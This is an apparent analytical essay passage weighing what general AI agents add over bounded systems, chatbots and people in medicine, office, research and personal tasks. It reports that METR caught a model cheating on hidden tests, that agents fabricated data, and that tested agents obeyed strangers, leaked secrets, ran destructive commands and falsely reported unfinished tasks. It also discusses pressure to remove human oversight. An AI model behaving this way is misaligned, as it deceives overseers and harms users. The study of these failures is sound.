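Other reasons for leaving the decision to a person don't depend on accuracy. The patient with the 25% threshold has a right to refuse the antibiotic even if refusing is a mistake. A defendant can reasonably want a judge who has to give reasons and answer for them. The law has to hold somebody liable when a decision causes harm. Sánchez points out that a doctor may currently be liable either for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. The body that handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

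Reasons of this second kind justify leaving a decision to a person only if that person has the time, information and authority to disagree. A clinician who clicks through forty alerts an hour takes the blame for decisions that the software has effectively made. A regulator may do better to let the system openly make decisions that are narrow and easy to audit. One such system screens people with diabetes for eye disease and gives its result without a specialist's review. In a trial of 900 people, it detected 87.2% of cases and cleared 90.7% of those without the disease, which met the targets agreed for US regulatory review.

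### What a general agent would add

None of these decisions is impossible without a general agent. People already make nearly all of them, and bounded programs make the high-frequency trades.

Leaving the final decision to a person often makes it less accurate. But the AI that beat the human-AI teams was only answering a question, as GPT-4 was when it scored 92%. An organisation that wants more accurate decisions can let a bounded system decide the cases where it is reliable and send the rest to people. A general agent might diagnose better by choosing which questions to ask and which tests to order, since real patients don't arrive as finished written cases, but none of these trials tested one.

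Speed is also little reason to use a general agent. The trading program and the eye screener act without a person's approval, and each does only one job. In other cases, removing the person saves minutes in a process that takes weeks.

A general agent could help most with human labour, though mainly with the work around the decision. The adviser in Nairobi could flag a heart defect for four cents, but it couldn't book the appointment. Somebody still has to do that, as well as find the old scans, get results from the laboratory and persuade a specialist to see the infant this week.

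## Long office, software and research tasks

Much office, software and research work consists of small jobs that each depend on how the last one went. This work makes the strongest case for general agents, because nobody can list the steps beforehand and the tools change from one step to the next. For example, when a sick infant is being referred to a specialist and the hospital has no record of an earlier scan, somebody has to ask the family which clinic took it.

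*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that do such work, calls this property openness. In closed work, the request comes with the relevant files, rules and tools, while in open work the agent has to discover them as it goes. In one example, a customer asks a bank to unlock a card, and the agent has to find the right policy and check the card's status before it learns that the card must stay locked because of a security hold. In another, new budget limits arrive in a team chat while the agent is filling in a purchase order, and it has to work out which entries they affect.

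Some long tasks are predictable enough to script, such as a nightly run over 10,000 invoices. Rules can also handle problems that come up often. A bank that deals with thousands of locked cards, for example, can write a rule for security holds. Agents have a bigger advantage over bounded systems when unexpected problems rarely recur.

### One fault, from report to repair

Suppose the battery company's dashboard shows one Sunday morning that twelve cells lost a third of their capacity overnight. The software calculates capacity by multiplying the discharge current by the time the discharge took. An agent with access to the company's code and data might proceed like this:

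1. It checks whether the cells or the software are at fault. The raw voltage readings look normal, so it suspects the software. A fixed workflow for repairing code assumes that the code is wrong, so a person would have to rule out the cells first.
2. It runs the capacity program on that night's data. The formula is right, but the program counts two hours where there are three hours of readings. The clocks went back that night, and a separate program that imports the readings ignores time zones. A workflow set up to search the dashboard's code would need a person to point it to the importer.
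3. It changes the importer to store universal time. A test then fails, because the program that schedules the robot reads the same table and expects local time. The agent changes the scheduler too. A workflow could try another patch to the importer, but a person would have to add the scheduler to its task.
4. It finds that no existing test covers a night when the clocks change, so it writes one from the twelve cells' data. The old code fails the test and the new code passes. A workflow can do this without help if its designers included a stage for writing tests.
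5. It searches the records and finds the same error in two earlier years. Somebody at the company now has to decide whether to alter old results, whichever kind of system found them.

The workflow needs a person three times before the repair is ready. Each intervention might take ten minutes, but if the workflow waits half a day for each one, an hour's work takes a day and a half. The agent saves both elapsed time and human labour, though a programmer could have done the whole repair without it.

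Locating, editing and testing were also the preset stages of the Agentless workflow. They suit many bugs but fail here because the cause was outside the program that showed the symptom. A company could extend the workflow to cover clock changes, but the next fault will probably have a different cause.

### Reliability over many steps

Small error rates compound, as Aguirre's 20-step example showed, and the problem grows with the length of the job. If mistakes are independent and any one of them ruins the job, an agent that is 99% reliable at each step succeeds at a 100-step job about 37% of the time and at a 1,000-step job about once in 23,000 attempts.

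But a mistake doesn't have to ruin the job. In the third step above, the agent broke the scheduler, a test revealed the problem and the agent fixed it. Steps are not independent when a later one can repair an earlier one. Suppose an agent notices and repairs nine of every ten mistakes. Only one step in a thousand then leaves an uncorrected error, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to 90%. It falls back to 37% only at 1,000 steps. Repairs take extra steps, so the real gain would be a little smaller.

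Mistakes also tend to cluster. An agent that misreads the request may get every later step wrong. In the extreme case, one job in 100 is wrong throughout and the other 99 are perfect. Each step is still right 99% of the time, but now 99% of the jobs succeed.

A system can correct an error only if something reveals it. Code produces error messages and failed tests, but a wrong assumption in a market report produces neither. Workflows can include checks too, but somebody has to foresee what to check and what the system should do when a check fails.

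### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents on whole tasks because a step-by-step success rate can't show how long a job an agent can handle. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on software and research tasks and ran AI agents on the same tasks. For each agent, it fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The horizon describes how difficult the task is, not how long the agent runs, which may be only a few minutes.

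OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The researchers credited the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, as one would expect from the arithmetic above.

By spring 2026, METR had too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR (2026) had introduced a suite of 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or longer, so a few successes or failures on those could change the estimate substantially.

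The 80% horizon is much shorter. It was about four hours for Mythos Preview, according to the writer Ramez Naam (Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). METR's curve has a simple form, in which each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by the same factor. If the 50% horizon is 16 hours and the 80% horizon is four, the odds of success on a task of *t* hours are 16 to *t*:

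| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 95% | about 50 minutes |
| 99% | about 10 minutes |

The last two rows are only rough because they extend the curve well beyond METR's published figures. Still, they show how much an agent's usefulness depends on whether somebody can check its work. A programmer who can run a test and try again may accept a 50% success rate, while a company that sends the result straight to a customer may need 99%.

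Some of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may come from errors in the human completion times. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting these errors might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, though the cut could be anywhere from zero to 60%. In the same analysis, METR considered the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty.

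Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. METR (2026) noted in January that they were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating software by looking at the screen, partly because the models processed images poorly. At that ratio, a 16-hour horizon would shrink to between 10 and 24 minutes. Much office work still happens in programs designed for a screen and mouse, although an agent can sometimes avoid the screen by writing code.

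Agents can also pass a test without doing the work. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had run in the same set-up. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated that cheating. In some tasks the model exploited faults in the test environment to learn about hidden tests or the expected answer. The battery company's agent could make the dashboard's tests pass by weakening them. An agent that uses tests to correct its mistakes therefore needs some tests that it can neither read nor change.

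In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Weak judgement is a more serious limit for general agents than task length, because they differ from workflows mainly in choosing what to do.

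### Agents and freelancers

Comparing agents with paid workers gives a better idea of what an employer would gain. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 hired freelancers with four agent set-ups on 16 tasks, such as checking attendance data, building a company web page and designing a logo. Three freelancers did each task. The agent set-ups were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source system OpenHands with each of two models.

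The agents finished 88 to 97% faster than the average worker and cost 90 to 96% less, but their work was worse. They sometimes fabricated data to produce a plausible result, or searched for other files when they couldn't read the ones supplied. They also wrote programs for almost everything, including visual design, where the human workers mostly used graphical software.

An agent that cheap can save money even if it usually fails. Suppose it costs 5% of a worker's fee, checking its work costs another 20%, and a worker redoes every failure at full price. The agent then saves money if it succeeds more than a quarter of the time. This calculation no longer holds if the agent invents data, because a checker may miss the invented data and looking for it makes checking more expensive.

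The freelancers could use AI themselves. Those who used it for help within their usual way of working were 24.3% more efficient, while those who handed whole processes over to it were 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and debug its work. The freelancers chose their own methods, so other differences between them may explain part of this. The study dates from 2025, and the work of newer models should need less debugging.

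Newer tests of professional work still produce low scores. In the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, agents attempt real freelance projects and people judge whether a client would accept the result. The best agent at launch scored 2.5%. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law. The leading models on it are all newer than the 2.5% result, and the best scored 12%.

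That model was Claude Opus 5.5, which cost an average of $51 per task, or roughly $430 per success. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that agents had up to eight hours per task and, in finance, had to search thousands of files for what they needed. Every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered some scores and SemiAnalysis deliberately chose difficult work, so the result doesn't mean that agents can do only 12% of what professionals do in a day.

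Researchers have tested agents far more thoroughly on programming than on most other office work. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, examined 43 agent benchmarks and found them concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field that employs 7.6% of American workers. They estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, but management accounts for only 1.4% of the benchmark tasks and law for 0.3%. Code is easier to test than a negotiation, so the evidence is best for work in which agents can most easily notice their own mistakes.

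### What people delegate to Codex

Records of actual use cover a wider range of work. OpenAI's Codex is an agent that can read files, run commands and edit code or documents for its user. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares the use of Codex and ChatGPT up to June 11, 2026.

| Group | Share of people using Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
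| OpenAI's own workers | Nearly all | 99.8% |
| Users with business accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| Users with personal accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |

The last column shows Codex's share of all the text that the two products generated for each group. This share is much larger than Codex's number of users would suggest, partly because its users are unusually active.

OpenAI was measuring its own product, and every author either works for the company or did the research as its paid contractor. Tokens are also a poor measure of value, because an agent that tries five repairs before one works generates more tokens than an agent that succeeds the first time. The division between the two products also doesn't match the division between agents and tools, since about 40% of exchanges with Codex used no outside tool, while 22% of those with ChatGPT did.

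Codex began as a tool for programmers, and software is still its main use. But its weekly users increased more than fivefold between January and June, with the fastest growth among people who aren't developers. In OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams, Codex generated almost none of the tokens in January, about 20% in early April and about 75% a month later. OpenAI had removed the usual obstacles by giving its staff unlimited use and training. In outside firms, Codex still accounted for only 1.9% of the average legal user's tokens.

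The study's figures on long tasks measure the share of users who requested them, not the share of tasks that were long. In December 2025, 35.4% of active personal users sent Codex at least one request that would have taken an experienced person an hour or more. In May 2026, 70.2% did. For requests of eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

More frequent use could produce such a rise even if the mix of tasks stayed the same. Suppose one request in twenty takes an hour or more. A person who sends ten requests in a month has a 40% chance of sending at least one that long, and a person who sends 25 has a 72% chance. Eight-hour requests grew twelvefold, which is harder to explain this way.

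A small OpenAI model estimated the times by reading the conversations, rather than anyone timing people at work. Johnston and colleagues checked the model on 1,000 programming puzzles and found that its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers. This suggests that the model can roughly rank short puzzles by difficulty, but it is little evidence about whether the model can recognise a day's work in an office. The estimates also cover what users requested, whether or not Codex finished it.

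Heavy users increasingly save their instructions as "skills", which Codex can reuse. The share of weekly users who invoked a skill rose from 5.4% at the start of March to 26.6% in June, and at OpenAI it was 96.2%. An agent following a skill can still choose its own steps, so a skill isn't quite a workflow. But people are writing down procedures once they have seen a job done a few times, and some of those jobs could later go to a bounded system.

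### More code, slightly more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that after programmers adopted AI tools, coding activity rose by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. Johnston and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that the human work after coding limits the gain. People still need to review the code, decide what to include in a release and deal with users, and faster coding gives reviewers more to read.

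An agent that could do those later steps might remove some of the delay. Johnston and colleagues also cite *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), in which Demirer, Horton and colleagues find that AI raises productivity most when it can do several neighbouring activities in a row. Every time the work goes back to a person, there is another handover, as in the three interruptions to the battery company's workflow. The low number of downloads is a different problem, because people wouldn't have any more reason to want the software if an agent released twice as much of it.

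*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026), a study from Perplexity and Harvard, compares an agent with a tool more directly. It matches tasks people did with Perplexity's search product to similar tasks they gave to Computer, its more autonomous product. In Johnston and colleagues' summary, Computer did substantially more of the work, finished tasks faster and led people to attempt a wider range of tasks.

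This supports the case for agents on both speed and labour. But Perplexity was studying its own product. Search alone is also a weak comparison, because an office without a general agent could still combine search with a chatbot, a few workflows and its existing staff.

### AI research inside the laboratories

AI companies have published their own figures on AI research, the work they most want to automate. In September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention.

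Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of tasks that their agents complete 80% of the time when used inside the companies. His estimates are about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for impossible requests and broken tools. By his calculation, estimates in the style of METR's chart are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

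Part of the difference arises because METR timed generally skilled people, and Naam says an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. That would leave a factor of three or four, which could come from vague instructions and messy code. Staff may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, so the success rate would understate the progress. Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt that benchmark hours translate directly into hours of office work. But they don't show that agents save little time, because an agent that reliably does a ten-minute job can do it hundreds of times a day.

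METR spent eleven weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's own capability index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of it.

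Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement. METR (2026) disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers.

Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. If they are right, something else must be limiting progress to 1.9 times its earlier rate. By Amdahl's law, this would happen if about half of the original research time went to things AI hasn't sped up, such as waiting for experiments to run. The staff may instead have overestimated their gains, which METR collected through informal polls and interviews. Or the gains may be too recent to appear in the index, since staff had reported gains only half as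 large a few months earlier.

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did all the engineering for two papers that the reviewers then rejected. They lacked the same judgement that AI lacked in METR's new tests. People still supply that judgement at Anthropic, where METR found that human researchers remained in control and that much of the acceleration came from using AI as a research assistant. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

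## Personal tasks

Outside work, people use AI for advice, such as whether a rash needs a doctor, and to make things, such as a letter to a landlord or a picture for an invitation. They might also like it to run errands, such as returning a pair of shoes. A chatbot that only answers can give the advice and write the letter. An errand requires a change outside the conversation, so either the system or the user has to act.

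### What people ask ChatGPT for

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on OpenAI's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model classified the messages without any person reading them. It labelled 49% as asking (the user wants information or advice), 40% as doing, and 11% as expressing (the user only shares a view or a feeling).

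Here, "doing" means producing something, such as an email, a table or some code. About two-thirds of the writing requests were for changes to text the user had supplied. None of the categories is specifically for errands.

Asking and doing were equally common in July 2024. A year later, asking had risen to 51.6% of messages and doing had fallen to 34.6%. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that asking is still the largest category outside work, though people are more than twice as likely to request an output when they use ChatGPT for work. Making and analysing pictures and other media has grown to 7.8% of messages.

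These figures come from a product that mostly answers questions, so they can't show how many errands people would hand over to an AI if they could. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) also leaves out Codex, though few people with personal accounts use it.

Usage data show that people value breadth in an adviser. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), six months after signing up, users had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first four weeks. This count is cumulative and can only rise, so the doubling is weaker evidence than it seems, but the same users were also sending 50% more messages a day.

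A survey in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* gives a better idea of what people would delegate. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of various tasks they would want an AI to do if it could do all of them, from 0 (none) to 4 (everything). Scores ranged from 1.51 for emotional support to 2.40 for travel. All the respondents had used AI before, and most liked it, so the general public may be less keen. The median amount respondents would pay to automate a travel task was only $3 a month.

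### Rebooking a cancelled flight

Suppose an airline cancels a woman's Friday evening flight to visit her sister. She has to decide which other flight to take, whether to give up Friday's hotel room, when to collect her hire car and what to tell her sister.

Without AI this takes her an hour. She spends 15 minutes finding flights with free seats, five choosing one and ten booking it. The hotel and the car take ten minutes each, the message takes five, and claiming back the fee for her reserved seat takes another five. (All the times in this example are illustrative.)

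A search tool only helps her find the flights faster. A chatbot can read her itinerary, recommend a flight that lands before the car rental desk closes, and draft the message and the claim, but she still has to make the changes on three websites. An agent asks which flight she prefers, works out the remaining details, and makes the changes once she approves them.

The airline could also offer a dedicated service. The airline already has her booking and a list of free seats, so the service can suggest two flights, book the one she taps and refund the seat fee.

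| Version | Decisions left to her | Her time | New permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search tool | 4 | 50 minutes | None |
| Chatbot | 4, with advice | 40 minutes | 1: read the itinerary |
| Airline's own service | 4 | 28 minutes | None |
| Chatbot and airline's service | 4, with advice | 24 minutes | 1: read the itinerary |
| General agent | 1, plus approvals | 8 minutes | 7: read her email and calendar, log in to three accounts, charge her card, send messages as her |

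The airline's service saves more time than the chatbot because it has access to the booking system, even though it understands far less. But it has no information about the hotel, and the airline has little reason to offer a seat on a rival's plane, an option the chatbot can point out.

The task needs breadth only for noticing that a later flight affects the car, and for dealing with whichever hotel and hire company she chose. If those two companies built services as good as the airline's, each change might take two minutes, and with the chatbot's help she would finish in eight minutes, as quickly as with the agent. The agent's advantage is that it can deal with companies that have no such service.

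That advantage depends on broad permissions. Stein distinguishes tools that connect to a single service from general-purpose ones, such as control of a web browser, and finds that the latter drove the recent growth in tools that take actions. A tool for the airline's system could restrict an agent to changing bookings, whereas a browser logged in to all the woman's accounts lets it do almost anything she could do in them.

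Developers limit the danger by requiring approval for some actions. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) describes Muse, a personal agent that works through a browser and connected apps but asks permission before sending a message or buying something. Many users seem to want this. One of Wheeler and colleagues' respondents wanted an AI to coordinate appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

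### Tests of personal and shopping agents

In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) tested assistants on 104 errands in a simulated world where invented businesses had websites, inboxes and phone lines. The errands included setbacks, such as a vendor who never replies. Another 60 tasks contained traps. In one, the user says "see what Dana thinks" about a draft but hasn't agreed to send it, so the assistant should ask before sending it.

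| System | Errands completed | Trap runs with no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Fo | 71% | 94% |
| Fo without its guardrails | 70% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with basic instructions | 64% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with basic instructions | 51% | 72% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash with basic instructions | 50% | 59% |
| OpenClaw, an open-source assistant | 42% | 74% |

Olieslagers and colleagues work for Wajo, the company that makes Fo, so its lead needs independent confirmation. OpenClaw also had fewer tools.

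The comparison between the two versions of Fo is more informative, because both ran on the same model. The guardrails hold back a doubtful message until the user approves it, or remove a private detail. They prevented half of the violations without reducing the number of completed errands. A smaller drawback was that most of the messages the privacy filter changed lost a detail the user had wanted to share. Still, a developer can evidently put useful bounds on a general agent without losing much of what it does.

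Failures reduce the time an agent saves. If the woman's agent completes 71% of such errands and she has to do the full hour's work herself for the rest, her average time rises from 8 minutes to about 25, slightly more than with the chatbot and the airline's service. This estimate probably overstates the loss, since the test errands were deliberately awkward and the agent may complete part of an errand before failing. But she can lose much more than an hour to a wrong booking.

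Shopping agents can also complete a purchase but buy the wrong thing. In 2025, Amine Allouah, Omar Besbes and colleagues sent agents to a mock online shop and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. The agents favoured certain positions on the page, which differed between models. In a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built the same year, agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which rewarded fast sellers over good ones. Wheeler and colleagues cite experiments in which people whose agents ran on weaker models got systematically worse deals. Newer models may do better. A chatbot that only recommends products could have the same biases, but the buyer sees its suggestions before paying.

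The most alarming failures come from agents with very loose permissions. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks testing agents that had email accounts, files, a lasting memory and a shell, which lets a program run almost any command on its computer. Agents obeyed strangers, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. One disabled its own email program to try to keep a secret. In several cases, agents reported finishing tasks that they hadn't finished.

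The paper presents eleven cases and doesn't estimate how often such things happen. Many of the researchers were trying to cause trouble, the agents resisted some of their attacks, and the models date from early 2026. Setting up the agents also took a lot of human work, even just to get them their own email accounts, and an owner has to subtract those hours from the time the agent saves.

### What a free adviser is worth

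People value advice highly, even when they have to finish the errand themselves. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one of seven sums between $1 and $500, chosen at random. The researchers estimated from the share who refused each sum that the average user would need $124.50 to give up the tools for the month.

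With about 115 million adult users, that comes to roughly $172 billion a year (124.50 × 115 million × 12). Economists call this consumer surplus, the benefit people get beyond what they pay. Nguyen estimates it at $183 billion for July 2026 in *What is generative AI worth?*. The growth since March came from new users, since the value per user fell slightly.

Revenue leaves out most of this value because three-quarters of the users surveyed had no paid subscription. A man who would have to be paid $30 to give up a free chatbot for a month adds $30 to consumer surplus and nothing to subscription revenue. A subscriber who gives up her chatbot also stops paying for it, so the amount she asks for is already net of the subscription price. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put worldwide consumer revenue from these tools at about $14 billion in 2025.

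The total depends heavily on the 12% of users who refused even $500. The median user would accept about $11. Counted at $500 each, the 12% contribute $60 of the $124.50 average. No money changed hands, so some of them may have been exaggerating. If they would really have accepted $100, the total would fall to about $106 billion. If some of them would need thousands, the total is too low.

Nearly half of the respondents also used AI for work, so the figure isn't purely personal. It also doesn't separate advice from action, and some of these products could already run errands by 2026. But 83% of respondents used them to find information, 55% for practical guidance and 54% for writing. Most of the value therefore probably comes from answers and drafts, which a general-purpose model can supply without permission to act. The survey doesn't measure how much an agent would add.

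### Learning, friendship and disability

Handing over some tasks defeats the purpose of doing them. A student who has an AI do his Spanish exercises learns very little Spanish. He would do better with an AI tutor that corrects his attempts. About 10% of the messages that Chatterji and colleagues classified were requests for tutoring or teaching. An agent could remember a friend's birthday, choose a present and write the card, but the card matters to her largely because somebody thought of her. The agent would be more useful for booking the train to visit her.

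Wheeler and colleagues found that people wanted to delegate less of a task if they worried that automating it would make life less fulfilling. The effect was small. One extra point of worry on a five-point scale was associated with 0.08 points less delegation, while one extra point of trust in the AI was associated with 0.47 points more. The survey measured what people want, which may be a poor guide to how delegation affects their language skills or friendships.

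For some disabled people, by contrast, having the errand done is worth far more than advice. Changing the flight, hotel and car might take three hours for someone who can't use their hands, and a blind traveller may find that the hotel's website doesn't work with a screen reader. Knowing which flight to take does little to solve either problem. A voice service from the airline would help with the flight, but every other inaccessible website would need its own fix. An agent that could operate all these websites might save its user hours every week, and spare them from asking a relative to handle their bank account.

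Such a user also takes a bigger risk. Someone who can't easily check the hotel's website has to rely on the agent's report that it changed the booking, and Shapira and colleagues found that such reports can be false.

### What individuals would lose without general agents

People can get almost all personal tasks done without a general AI agent, since they already run their own errands or get someone to help. Some people, though, can't do an errand themselves and have nobody to ask. A paid assistant could do it for them, but an agent may be the only option they can afford.

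Agents don't yet offer better results. A chatbot can give the same advice, and the best system in Olieslagers and colleagues' test left 29% of its errands unfinished. An agent can secure something scarce faster, such as the last seat on the next flight while the traveller is in a meeting. But the airline could build a program that would hold that seat for her within seconds.

People would mainly lose time, which in the flight example is 16 minutes if the agent succeeds. They would lose less if more companies opened their systems to dedicated services, as airlines and large hotel chains have good reason to do. A plumber or a family-run guesthouse probably never will, so somebody would still have to write to them, wait for a reply and adjust the other plans.

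## Why developers add agency, and what it costs

Even if a chatbot gives a traveller perfect advice about her cancelled flight, she may still have to deal with three websites herself. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* bases its economic argument on this kind of leftover work. Gwern points out that people would rather arrive without driving than get directions from Google Maps. Excellent advice about a price is useless to an investor if the price lasts only a few microseconds.

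Competition strengthens the argument. Even if most firms prefer to keep people in charge, a few won't, and if those few are faster or cheaper, the rest have to follow or lose customers. The pressure also grows as AI improves, because human approval accounts for a larger share of the time each task takes (Amdahl's law again). Eventually firms may profit from replacing a person with an AI that is worse in many ways but much faster.

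Official promises may not keep humans in control either. Gwern writes that the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough drone pilots, and that operational pressure seemed to be turning those it had into rubber stamps. By 2019, he says, Pentagon papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people would only audit afterwards.

Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, applies the same logic to whole companies. It describes a hypothetical firm whose AI does the research, negotiates the contracts and allocates the capital, all better than rivals whose staff work with AI. If people only slow the firm down, its owners have a strong incentive to stop taking part. The essay warns that markets could end up serving machines at least as much as people.

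All this is a good reason to make AI systems independent, but a weaker reason to make them broad. Driverless taxis and trading programs are bounded systems that already deliver outcomes. Customers who want outcomes will push developers towards general agents mainly where jobs are too small or irregular to justify building a product for each one.

### How products changed, and where they didn't

People wanted agents well before agents worked. In spring 2023, programmers put GPT-4 in a loop called AutoGPT, which set its own sub-tasks. It became very popular, although it often got stuck. Two years later OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which VentureBeat said could search the web, run code and analyse files within a single task. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI released an open-source coding agent alongside them as it tried to get ahead of its rivals.

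Even then, the agents weren't good enough for much professional work. The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who wrote in February 2026 that coding agents "basically didn't work before December". It also quotes an engineer who now considers himself more of an AI manager. One agent writes his code, another tests it, and he reviews the result before it goes into production.

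This fits Gwern's prediction that buyers will prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse. But the engineer still reviews the code, programming is unusually easy to test, and under 1% of people with personal ChatGPT accounts were using Codex in June 2026. The evidence that adopting agents helps a firm beat its competitors is even weaker, since programmers with AI tools wrote far more code but released only 30% more software.

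Gwern allows that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the change. These exceptions cover a good deal of the economy. He doubts that airline pilots make flying safer, because human error now causes most accidents, but regulators still require two pilots on an airliner. Accident statistics, however, leave out the crashes that pilots prevented. Radiologists still read the mammograms that software rates as low-risk, partly because somebody has to answer for a missed cancer. In law, poor reliability alone may keep AI in an advisory role, since every agent SemiAnalysis tested on legal work scored zero.

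The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects such obstacles to last. He told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that more capable models will take decades to have their economic effects because so much has to go right first. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he compares agents sold as drop-in replacements for workers to the first electric factories. Owners replaced the steam engine with electric power, changed nothing else and were disappointed. Factories took 40 years to reorganise around the assembly line.

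The analogy may overstate the delay, because an electric motor couldn't help redesign the factory and an agent might. Narayanan would reply that even software companies have only started to adopt agents and haven't yet reorganised around them. He mostly disputes the speed of the change, while Gwern's claim is about its direction.

### The collaborative alternative

In October 2026, Narayanan and the Stanford economist Gabriel Unger also disputed the direction of AI research. They reject the idea that AI inherently favours automation. They think it can develop in several directions, like any technology, and that too much research aims to replace people and too little aims to build AI that works with them. They attribute this partly to economic incentives and partly to the culture of computer science. They don't object to automation itself, and they accept that some of its opponents are only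 protecting themselves.

If they are right, the success of agents since 2025 is weaker evidence for Gwern's argument than it looks, because buyers could only pick from the products that researchers had chosen to develop.

The essay turns the complaint into technical problems. One is to build "white box" agents, which show their sources, assumptions, methods and doubts as they work, so that a person can step in. That takes training data on how people do a job as well as on what they produce. Programmers have huge public archives that record every revision. Law and medicine have no such archive, and a finished Renaissance painting comes with no record of the painter's earlier attempts. Unger and Narayanan ask readers to imagine a world without open-source software, in which coding agents learned to write only the machine code that computers run. Programmers couldn't read or build on it, and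 would feel replaced. They suggest that other professions are heading for roughly the same situation.

Agents are also slow. Today's chatbots answer quickly but superficially, while a more thorough agent can leave the user waiting for 20 minutes. Many programmers say that supervising agents has left them overloaded and deprived them of flow, the state of being absorbed in a task. Unger and Narayanan also want people to be able to steer an agent while it works, instead of giving it instructions and checking the result at the end. Such steering could have helped the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, which dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours when nobody was there to object.

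Others have noticed the same neglect. *Agency + Automation*, a 2019 talk at the AI conference NeurIPS, argued that the focus on full automation left out a promising range of designs. Gervasio, Sequeira and colleagues (2025), in *AI as Collaborative Partner*, describe much of the current work on human-AI teams as people supervising agents that follow orders, with rigid turn-taking. Wang and Lu (2025), in *Interaction, Process, Infrastructure*, think today's tools lack the structure for sustained collaboration, and propose a structure that lets people inspect and rearrange the steps of the work. But all these researchers work on collaboration, so we would expect them to think it is neglected. Wang and Lu work at Microsoft, so at least one large company is funding the alternative.

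The evidence that collaboration would be worthwhile is weaker. Unger and Narayanan say a small but growing number of businesses have come to favor it after disappointing results with automation. They describe their research directions as tentative and the idea that better agents could restore flow as a hypothesis.

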